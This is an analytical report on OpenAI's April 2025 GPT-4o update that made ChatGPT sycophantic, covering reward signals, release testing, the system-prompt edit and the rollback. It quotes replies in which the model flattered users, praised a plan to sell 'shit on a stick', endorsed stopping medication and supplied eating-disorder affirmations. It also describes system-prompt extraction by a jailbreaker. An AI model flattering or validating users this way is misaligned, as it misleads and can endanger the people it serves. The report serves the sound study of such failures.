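# The GPT-4o sycophancy episode of April 2025, from prompt change to full rollback

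## What sycophancy is and how ChatGPT's behaviour is set

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Late on 27 April OpenAI edited the hidden instructions that precede every ChatGPT conversation, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of two accounts that the company published within a week.

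OpenAI published the shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a fault that affected one user in a thousand would have affected half a million people in a week.

### The weights and the system prompt

The Sunday edit and the Monday replacement changed different parts of the system. A language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that a program uses to compute what text is likely to come next. The developer first trains the model on a huge amount of raw text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model answers people.

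OpenAI describes two steps of post-training for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a broad set of ideal replies written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

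A reward signal is a score used in training to rate a model's replies. OpenAI combines several, covering whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and the weight given to each affects the outcome as much as the signals themselves. In an invented example with two signals, reply A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for friendliness, while reply B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent of the total, A scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, B scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards replies like B, although neither signal has changed. Giving weight to user ratings can favour agreeable replies in the same way.

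Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the episode for policymakers, says that sycophancy comes from training data, context and the framing of prompts acting together, and that no single feature turns it on or off. Developers therefore cannot simply delete it from the model's weights after training.

The system prompt is much easier to access. It is text in ordinary English that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, to tell the model how to behave. The model computes each word of its reply from everything that precedes it, so a sentence in the system prompt can influence every answer. On 29 April, the software developer Simon Willison published leaked extracts from ChatGPT's system prompt, which show that the version in force after the Sunday edit included the words "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" (Willison, 2025).

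Editing a prompt takes minutes and costs almost nothing. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, says in its guidance for developers that prompt changes give nearly instantaneous results, while fine-tuning can take hours or days and needs high-end processors, a lot of memory and labelled examples. Those are general figures for developers adapting a model. A full ChatGPT update takes more work because OpenAI tests many small training adjustments separately, merges them into one model and then evaluates the result. By its own count, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since May 2024.

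Going back to an earlier version falls in between, because it changes the weights that serve users but needs no new training. The delay comes from moving traffic to the old weights. OpenAI said the April rollback took 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that succeeded GPT-4o that August, states that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than post-training does. One reason is that a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any tendency produced by training remains and the prompt has to outweigh it. A model also follows its system prompt only as well as it has been trained to. The same document describes training models to put system messages ahead of instructions from developers and users.

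How much a line of text can do against a trained tendency is something researchers can measure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of openly available models, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the options. Their two main quantities are:

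- gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer), measured without the sentence
- push = the amount by which the sentence shrinks that gap

The suggested answer can overtake the model's own answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80 per cent and the suggested one 10 per cent, the gap is log 8, or about 2.1, and a sentence with a push of 1.5 leaves the original answer ahead. If the probabilities are 50 and 30 per cent, the gap is only about 0.5, and the same sentence puts the suggested answer ahead. These numbers do not carry over to ChatGPT, because the study used small models and its added sentences were claims about the answer, not instructions about manner. The same reasoning probably applies, though, so an instruction against flattery will work well where the model leans only slightly towards flattery and poorly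 where training has made it lean strongly.

### Flattery, agreement and validation

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put pleasing the user, through flattery, agreement or validation, ahead of truth or the user's interest. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so a test that counts every agreement as a fault will mislead. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its measurement. Its automated grader first classifies the user's claim as valid, refuted, contested or impossible to check, then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. It records a fault only when the reply fails to challenge a claim that called for correction.

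Flattery is praise that the user has not earned. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A user presented as a therapist offered a thin argument for the morality of being a physician, that "being there seems better than walking away", and the model called it a nuanced answer that most people would not reach naturally. Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. Praise for working out 5 + 5 is kind when given to a child but absurd when given to a mathematics professor. The study therefore estimates how much praise is warranted by the quality of the contribution and the person's expected ability, and counts only the praise beyond that amount.

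The simplest case of agreement with a false claim is a model agreeing with a user who writes that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts such agreement as sycophancy only if the claim contradicts the answer the model would otherwise have given. This condition separates sycophancy from ignorance, since a model that tells every user the wrong capital doesn't meet it.

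Validation, in which the model endorses what the user feels, has done or plans to do, is harder to identify because there is often no fact to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describe a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that their actions make sense and were right for them. The reply literally disagrees with the user but gives the reassurance they were hoping for, so a test of agreement alone would miss it. To measure validation, the researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. Across 11 models, the replies cleared the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

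OpenAI wrote that the April version of GPT-4o flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

A model can do badly on one of these behaviours and well on another. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a factual answer, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with errors of fact or logic, while only 12 covered explicit praise and 11 covered explicit validation of emotions.

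Specialists also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, and 94.3 per cent called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. But their individual ratings of 24 sample behaviours matched poorly, with a reliability of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a scale from −3 to +3, unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and a deferential tone only 0.21. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that a model has become "less sycophantic" unless they know which behaviour was measured.

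### A known problem

AI researchers were writing about sycophancy years before April 2025. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra described sycophants as people who do whatever makes you happy in the short term, regardless of the consequences. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) treats this passage as one of the sources of the modern concept. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published tests for the behaviour in "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations". The tests used political, philosophical and research questions on which people disagree, and checked whether a model's answer followed the user's stated view. According to Yao and colleagues' summary of the result, large models already sided with the user before any post-training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither added to the tendency nor removed it.

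Later work has complicated that finding. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt. Dropping an answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. So post-training can add one kind of sycophancy, while the other exists before any training on a reward signal.

Anthropic's 2022 test questions are public, and Georgetown Law lists them among the resources developers can use to check a model. They might not have caught the April update, because they measure agreement with users' stated opinions, and much of what went wrong that month was praise and encouragement.

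### What the Model Spec asked for

OpenAI also had a written rule against sycophancy in its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. The version current when the update went out, dated 11 April 2025, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", where OpenAI wrote that the assistant's job is to help people, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

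When a question has an objective answer, the model should give the same facts however the user words the question. It may acknowledge or empathise with a user's reasons for a view, but it should not change its position solely to agree. For subjective questions, such as requests to critique the user's work, OpenAI asks for constructive feedback and compares the ideal assistant to a firm sounding board rather than a sponge that hands out praise.

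The worked examples are stricter than the general wording. In one, a user submits a haiku about fast food in a hotel room, and a reply violates the guidance if it praises the imagery without mentioning that the poem departs from the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. In another, a user asks about a definition of the electoral college and adds that it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI labels a reply sycophantic if it calls the definition great and suggests no changes, even though that reply contradicts the user. A neighbouring section also forbids white lies. If a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, the model should not say that she surely will.

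The sycophancy section covers feelings only briefly. It permits empathy but gives no guidance on when empathy becomes encouragement, which is where the April model gave some of its worst responses. Ye and colleagues make a similar observation about the February 2025 version, whose section on sycophancy focused on agreement with the user's positions.

The rule was also a default. OpenAI sorts the instructions in the Model Spec by authority. Nobody outside the company can override a platform-level rule, but the sycophancy rule is user-level, so a user or developer can override it by saying so explicitly. Someone who asks outright for nothing but praise may get it, but the model should not infer from a hopeful tone that the person wants praise.

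The Model Spec affects a model only indirectly, when OpenAI rewards replies that conform to it in post-training or puts an instruction into the system prompt. OpenAI warns in the document that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, cites the April update as a case of a model doing what its specification prohibited. The 11 April version of the spec was 13 days old when the release began.

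## How the April update was built, tested and approved

The version of GPT-4o that the April update replaced was a month old. OpenAI had announced it on 27 March in a single tweet (reproduced in Willison, 2025), promising better handling of detailed instructions and hard coding problems, more intuition and creativity, and fewer emojis. It reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. OpenAI staff reportedly called this version GG and its April successor HH.

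### From many candidates to one

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the fullest account of how OpenAI chose the version called HH. The New York Times report draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers used slightly different recipes to make many versions of GPT-4o, aiming to improve it at science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. It then ran A/B tests, comparing ratings and usage between users given a new version and users who kept the old one. HH stood out in these tests because, according to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

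OpenAI says the update's changes included fresher data, better use of memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations), and better use of user feedback. The feedback change included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but only tests of the finished candidate could show how the changes would work together.

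By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important yardstick at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update and had worked on products at Dropbox and Instacart before joining the company. In early 2023, OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley told the Times that this was controversial, because researchers had until then judged their work by whether it impressed people, and some asked why usage should matter. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, defends the measure by saying that people come back to a product they find useful. That is often true, but people may also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them, and a count of returning users doesn't distinguish between the two reasons.

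The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article carried by To Vima, that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. It also reported that researchers trained updates to the model on users' choices in millions of head-to-head comparisons between slightly different answers. This weakens the A/B test as a check, because the test measured user approval and training had already pushed the model towards replies that users approve of. If approval is a poor guide to quality in some conversations, both training and testing would be misled in those conversations.

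Choosing the top-rated version from several candidates can make the error larger. If the versions differ a little in how much they flatter, and flattery raises ratings, the top-rated version will tend to be one of the more flattering ones, even if nobody at the company wants that.

### What the review could catch

In its 2 May post, OpenAI described the checks a new version goes through before release. These checks differ considerably in what they measure and how much they can affect the decision to launch.

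| Check | What it measures | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Helped narrow the field; OpenAI describes no veto |
| Vibe checks | How the model feels to experts who talk with it, judged against the Model Spec | Advisory in practice |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do with the model; also answers on suicide and health | Launch-blocking |
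| Hallucination and deception tests | Invented facts and misleading replies | Mostly tracked progress |
| Frontier-risk checks | Capacity for severe harm, such as cyberattacks or bioweapons | Among the safety checks, for potentially frontier models |
| Red teaming | Known and new harms that testers deliberately try to provoke | Among the safety checks, for frontier models and risky new products |
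| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | No published threshold; decisive for HH |

HH generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, but none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects the user's manner or views back at them, but it had not built that work into its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was also preparing tests for sycophancy. Some AI experts were astounded that it did not already have a sycophancy test, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

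OpenAI therefore had a written rule against sycophancy but no release test for it. The day before the rollback, a critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called the Model Spec the core of OpenAI's approach to alignment and found it concerning that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

A good test for sycophancy would have been hard to write, partly because of ChatGPT's memory, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. Offline evaluations use a fixed set of prompts, but a real user's saved facts and past conversations can change the model's answers. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. To test for this, the company would have to invent users with realistic histories, and Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to cover the full range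 of normal use this way. More generally, he thinks OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it extended its tests.

The safety evaluations had the power to stop HH, but they mostly tested whether the model would refuse dangerous requests from malicious users. Someone who shows the model a poor business plan and hopes for praise hasn't asked for anything dangerous, so there is nothing for the model to refuse.

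Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, found that a refusal test is a poor measure of sycophancy. He collected 8,830 replies from eight versions of Google's Gemini to 350 prompts designed to draw out sycophancy. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the eight, and it scored replies from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. When Keough reduced the refusal score to either refused or complied, it accounted for only 29 per cent of the variance in the sycophancy scores. Demands for praise produced an average sycophancy score of 3.27, against 1.72 for requests to help with something unethical. Keough also read four judges' written reasons for their scores. On a quarter to a third of votes, the judges noted that the user had asked for nothing harmful.

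Keough's study is supporting evidence at best. Its main judge, a Gemini model, scored its own replies and those of the other Gemini models. The five people who checked its scores included Keough and three members of his family, and he did not examine any company's working safety test. Still, the gap he describes matches the one in OpenAI's review.

The questions about suicide and health came closer to what went wrong in April, because false reassurance on those subjects can be dangerous, but they covered only part of the problem. OpenAI listed encouragement of impulsive actions among HH's faults, and a user can prompt that without mentioning suicide or health, for example by writing excitedly about quitting a job that afternoon.

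OpenAI may not have run frontier-risk checks or red teaming on HH. It reserves both for models that might be at the frontier, and also uses red teaming for risky new products. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle, and its post does not mention running either. Tests for bioweapons would not have helped detect flattery, but red teaming might have, because long contact with a model can reveal an emotional pull that a list of prompts would not. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when outside testers tried ChatGPT's new voice mode in 2024, they thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it at the end that they would miss it.

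### How approval can rise while advice gets worse

The A/B test was the only check in which ordinary users tried HH. OpenAI judged the results by aggregate figures, which can mislead.

A new model can raise average user approval while losing approval in one type of conversation. In a hypothetical test, an old model and a new one each have 1,000 conversations. Of these, 900 are routine requests, such as for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, and in the other 100 the user wants an opinion on a risky personal plan. Users of the old model give a thumbs-up in 70 per cent of conversations of each type, or 700 in total. The new model is warmer, and approval of routine conversations rises to 76 per cent, or 684. But it also gushes over the risky plans. Most of those users find this useless, and only 40 of the 100 approve. Total approvals rise to 724, so average approval is up by 2.4 percentage points,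 while approval in the conversations about risky plans has fallen by 30 points.

Breaking the results down by topic would reveal this fault, but not if the users with risky plans enjoy hearing that their ideas are brilliant. If 80 of the 100 approve, the total rises to 764 and both groups look better than before, even though the advice is just as bad. The harm comes later, after the user has resigned or spent the savings, and the thumbs-up stays in the data. To find the fault then, someone has to judge the replies by a standard other than whether the user liked them.

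OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. It has described the participants only as a small number of users, and a small trial also produces few examples of rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a trial of 20,000 conversations will contain about two such failures, while ChatGPT's full audience would produce many.

Tests of a later model show how a review that looks only at the average can miss bad cases. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots behave in conversations that can feed a delusion, reports an average escalation score of only 0.28 for ChatGPT-5. But the standard deviation between conversations was 0.44, and the researchers describe a long tail of bad cases.

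In its first account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI was describing how it had shaped the model, but a short trial would have the same weakness, because users who enjoy compliments at first may later find them irritating or come to depend on them.

OpenAI also had some reason to doubt that a rise in daily use or returning users was a good sign. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since people who are already lonely may turn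 to a chatbot more.

### What the testers noticed

Model Behavior, the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. A team member told the Times that HH felt off, that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

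Both accounts can be accurate. Staff may have used the word "sycophancy" freely on Slack without anyone recording it as a test finding. If so, the people who decided received a weaker warning. A complaint about tone sounds like a matter of taste, whereas sycophancy breaches the Model Spec, which the testers were supposed to apply. The two overlapped in this case, since excessive praise is partly a matter of tone.

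Neither account settles how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote its version within a week of the rollback, when it had an interest in showing that it hadn't ignored a plain warning. The Times's sources spoke months later, after users' families had begun suing the company, and hindsight may have made the warning seem clearer than it was. But the detail about the Slack channel comes from three people and is quite specific, so it is hard to believe that the testers had only a vague feeling.

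The accounts also differ on the order of events. In the Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the vibe check after HH had won its A/B test. OpenAI lists vibe checks before A/B tests but doesn't say they always happen in that order. If the Times has the order right, the testers were objecting to a version that users had already preferred.

Some warning had also come from outside the company. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails made the company aware of the new behaviour. They came before HH was released, so they were not evidence against HH in particular, but they gave OpenAI reason to check the next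 update for the same behaviour.

At that point, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so the company could not tell how common such exchanges were.

### The decision to launch

By OpenAI's own description, the choice was whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and a good A/B test because of subjective flags from expert testers. It launched because of the positive signals from users. Written out as a safety argument, a chain of claims and evidence for releasing a system, the reasoning was roughly this:

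1. HH did well on the offline evaluations and met the safety bar.
2. Users who tried HH preferred it and came back more often.
3. The evidence against HH consisted of testers' impressions, which nobody had measured.
4. HH was therefore an improvement for users, and OpenAI should release it.

The premises were largely true, but the conclusion follows only if the tests would have revealed a serious fault in behaviour and whatever users prefer in a trial is good for them. OpenAI had no sycophancy test, which undermines the first assumption. The second fails for sycophancy because users can prefer flattering answers that are bad for them.

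Invented probabilities can illustrate how much each piece of evidence should have counted. Suppose one candidate model in ten has a serious sycophancy problem. Offline evaluations that don't test for sycophancy are about as likely to go well for a sycophantic model as for a sound one, so good results leave the chance of a problem at 10 per cent. Suppose also that sycophantic models win their A/B tests 80 per cent of the time and sound ones 60 per cent, because users like flattery. A win then raises the chance to about 13 per cent. If testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of sycophantic models and 15 per cent of sound ones, and their unease is independent of the A/B result, it raises the chance further, to about 37 per cent. On these figures, the results OpenAI relied on gave no reassurance about sycophancy, and the testers' unease, which it discounted, was the most informative evidence it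 had.

The calculation depends on how often testers are uneasy about models that turn out fine, and on this point OpenAI's decision has a reasonable defence. Lambert points out that odd-feeling models are common in AI development, and that it is hard to say what is wrong with one, or even whether anything is. He notes that many programmers found Anthropic's Claude 3.7 stranger and worse than its predecessor. If testers had also felt uneasy about 60 per cent of sound models, their report on HH would have carried no information. OpenAI has not published a comparison of earlier vibe checks with what happened after release, so outsiders cannot tell how much to trust this one.

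Lambert estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check before the release, nearly all of them good. He argues that researchers learn to improve whatever they can measure, and that with so many measurements they can easily believe they are covering everything important. Willison (2025) is harsher, and says OpenAI's biggest miss in the episode was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

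These criticisms suggest different remedies. A sycophancy test would supply the missing measurement, while giving the testers more weight would mean letting their judgement delay a launch even when the metrics looked good. The test would have been enough for this fault, but the next unexpected behaviour may again be one that no test covers. OpenAI accepted both criticisms and wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other evaluations.

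OpenAI also had options besides releasing HH or holding it back on a hunch. Staff could have checked the testers' impression by reading a sample of replies from HH and GG side by side and counting the excessive praise. The testers' complaint, as the Times reports it, was specific enough to guide such a count. The company also had other finalists from the A/B tests, although versions built in similar ways might have shared the fault.

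Altman announced the update on 25 April and wrote that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The release note, which BGR quoted, mentioned better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. According to Neowin (2025), OpenAI claimed the new version had better "vibes" but gave no updated benchmark scores, because the improvements were harder to quantify. OpenAI had set aside its own testers' doubts partly because they were subjective, yet it was asking the public to accept gains that it could not easily measure.

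OpenAI did not publish a safety report for the April update because it publishes them only for big launches and treated this update as minor. Developers also could not yet access the new version through OpenAI's API, so outside researchers lacked the usual way to run large automated tests on it.

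## The first weekend and the change to the system prompt

Users were complaining about flattery by the time OpenAI finished releasing the update, and OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later. Much of the public record of those days consists of posts on X:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began the release.
- Friday 25 April: OpenAI completed the release, and Altman announced it. A user wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), a reprint of an article from the business magazine Inc.
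- Saturday 26 April: The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which began as a report on the launch, quoted Altman's admission that the model still "glazes too much". Glazing is slang for heaping praise on someone.
- Sunday 27 April: Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he also saw some very good parts. He promised fixes, "some today and some this week". Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduced the post. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt.

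OpenAI later wrote that it spent the two days after the release monitoring usage and feedback, and that by Sunday the model was clearly not meeting expectations. Altman had already admitted on Friday that it flattered too much. He may have been thinking partly of GG, the older version, because "lately" is an odd word to use about a model that had only reached everyone that day.

In his Sunday post he blamed more than one update, and the dates of some complaints support him. Entrepreneur quotes Craig Weiss, a software engineer, calling ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met", but Weiss wrote that on 18 April, six days before the release of HH began. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* traces the excess to the update of 27 March and mentions Reddit threads about it with thousands of upvotes. Entrepreneur also cites a complaint by the product executive Claire Vo, but she was writing about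 GPT-4.1, a separate OpenAI model. HH therefore seems to have worsened a fault that GG already had, and some of the complaints in that week's press are not evidence about HH.

### The replies that users posted

In the best-known reply, ChatGPT called a Reddit user's joke plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". According to the user, it also recommended putting $30,000 into the business. Willison (2026) gives this as his favourite example in *sycophancy*, a running collection of his blog posts on the subject. The user also posted the prompt, so other people could try it while HH was still running.

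Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, asked ChatGPT in deliberately misspelled English what his IQ was and how many people he was "gooder than at thinkin". The Star reports that ChatGPT put him "easily in the 130-145 range", above roughly 98 to 99.7 per cent of people.

AISafetyMemes, a commentary account on X that often criticizes AI companies, posted one of two easily confused exchanges about medication that circulated. In it, the user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family over radio signals coming through the walls. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* describes the message as an example prompt, so it was a test rather than a patient's account. VentureBeat (2025) later reported that the model had praised the pretend user's clarity and self-trust. A Verge editor who entered the same text got a more measured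 answer, according to Del Valle's *New ChatGPT 'glazes too much,' says Sam Altman*.

In the other medication case, a Reddit user said that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication, and quoted it as replying, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI declined to comment on the case to the BBC, Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. In *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), Live Science wrote only that ChatGPT "appeared" to say it was proud of the user.

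Another tester pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article citing Bloomberg, groups this case with the flattery, but it was at least as much a failure to refuse, because the tester had asked outright for something dangerous.

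The public evidence for the business plan, the IQ estimate and both medication replies consists of users' posts. A screenshot can leave out earlier messages or personal settings that would explain the reply, and people share the most striking answers they get. These examples therefore can't show how often HH answered this way, and some may also give a misleading picture of the exchange they came from.

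Journalists' first-hand accounts are better sourced because they come from named people, but the behavior they describe is milder. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, writes that when she asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer" and praised her "great instincts". OpenAI has admitted the general pattern, including that the model encouraged impulsive actions, so only the individual exchanges are in doubt.

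### The old wording and the new

OpenAI did not publish the system prompt from before or after the Sunday edit. Willison asked on X whether anyone had captured both, and Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for getting models to bypass their restrictions, already had them. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets the two texts side by side. Willison posted it at about 7:30 p.m. California time on Monday, while the rollback was still under way, although Goldman describes the new text as the prompt that followed the rollback.

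Leaked prompts need some caution, because a model can invent one. *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* (2025) records a user's attempt to extract the prompt on 6 May. ChatGPT first gave generic answers and then a simulated set of instructions. The user rejected both and kept asking until it produced a text they accepted as real. That text contains the same new sentences that Pliny had found. The match is good evidence that the sentences are real, but it would be weaker if the user had already read Pliny's version and kept asking until ChatGPT's text matched it.

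The main phrases, with the effect each would probably have on a reply, are these:

| Prompt | Phrase | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Old | "adapt to the user's tone and preference" | The model copies the user's style. It might also read "preference" as covering what the user hopes to hear. |
| Old | "Try to match the user's vibe" | An excited user gets an excited answer, and a dry user gets a dry one. |
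| Old | "showing genuine curiosity" | The model takes an interest in what the user has said. |
| New | "Engage warmly yet honestly" | The model stays friendly but points out faults. |
| New | "Be direct" | The model gives its view without a cushion of compliments. |
| New | "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" | The model drops praise that nothing in the user's work supports, while earned praise remains acceptable. |
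| New | "Maintain professionalism and grounded honesty" | The tone becomes more formal, and the model keeps its claims to what it can support. |

The old wording is risky mainly with a user who is already carried away, because a model that matches their mood will encourage them. It contains no instruction to praise the user.

### Whether the old prompt was to blame

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, announced the edit on Monday as the company's "first fix" for the flattery. He wrote that OpenAI had launched with a "system message" (another name for the system prompt) "that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found an "antidote". In the rest of the post, which VentureBeat quotes, he said GPT-4o should now be "slightly better" and would keep improving over the week.

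McLaughlin described the problem as one that a bad prompt had caused and a better one would fix. Willison at first accepted this and introduced the old text as the prompt that caused the sycophancy. On 30 April he noted that OpenAI had not confirmed whether removing the line about the user's vibe was part of the fix, but said he would believe it was until the company denied it. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback.

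OpenAI's confirmation was less direct than the correction suggests. The correction links to Willison's own summary of the company's 2 May post. In that post, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to changes in training. It neither mentions the line from the old system prompt nor expressly rules out that prompt as a cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, points out in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that OpenAI's account leaves open whether the system prompt had also changed with the update.

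Other evidence also suggests that the line was not the main cause. Willison cites observers who had found it in ChatGPT's prompt long before the update. Pliny's archive of leaked prompts, elder-plinius (2025), contains a nearly identical line in a prompt dated 16 April for o3 and o4-mini, two other OpenAI models. *OpenAI o3 System Prompt 2025-06-02* (SokolskyNikita, 2025) shows that the line was still in o3's prompt on 2 June, five weeks after the edit. If OpenAI had concluded that the line made models sycophantic by itself, it would probably have removed it there too. In the same essay that discusses HH, Lambert complains about o3's hallucinations but not about flattery.

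Whiton's exchange supports the same conclusion, if his screenshot is genuine. He wrote in broken English, and ChatGPT replied in fluent, standard English that he was exceptionally intelligent, flattering him without matching how he wrote.

Even so, McLaughlin may have been partly right. The evidence makes the old prompt an unlikely root cause, but it doesn't rule out that the prompt contributed. A line that has little effect in o3 could have more in a model whose training already inclines it to please, because the line would reinforce that tendency. McLaughlin also didn't say which part of the prompt had caused the unintended effects.

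The new wording also lasted longer than Willison's correction suggests. The prompt in *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* dates from a week after the rollback and still includes the sentence against flattery. OpenAI had restored the old weights but kept the new instructions, so ChatGPT was not exactly as it had been before 24 April.

### What an instruction can do to a trained tendency

Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, took questions on Reddit hours after the rollback. According to VentureBeat, she said that system prompts can shape a model's tone and its adherence to policy, but are too blunt to reliably steer subtler behaviour, such as disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI was relying more on changes to training for that. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, also suggested during the rollback that prompting alone could not easily undo a trained tendency.

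A prompt can still do a good deal where that tendency is weak. Suppose, using invented figures, that the new wording cuts the odds of a fawning answer to a fifth of what they were. A request that used to draw a fawning answer 50 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 1) now draws one about 17 per cent of the time, but a request that used to draw one 95 per cent of the time (19 to 1) still draws one 79 per cent of the time. An edit of that strength would make ChatGPT much less irritating in ordinary use but leave the worst conversations almost as bad.

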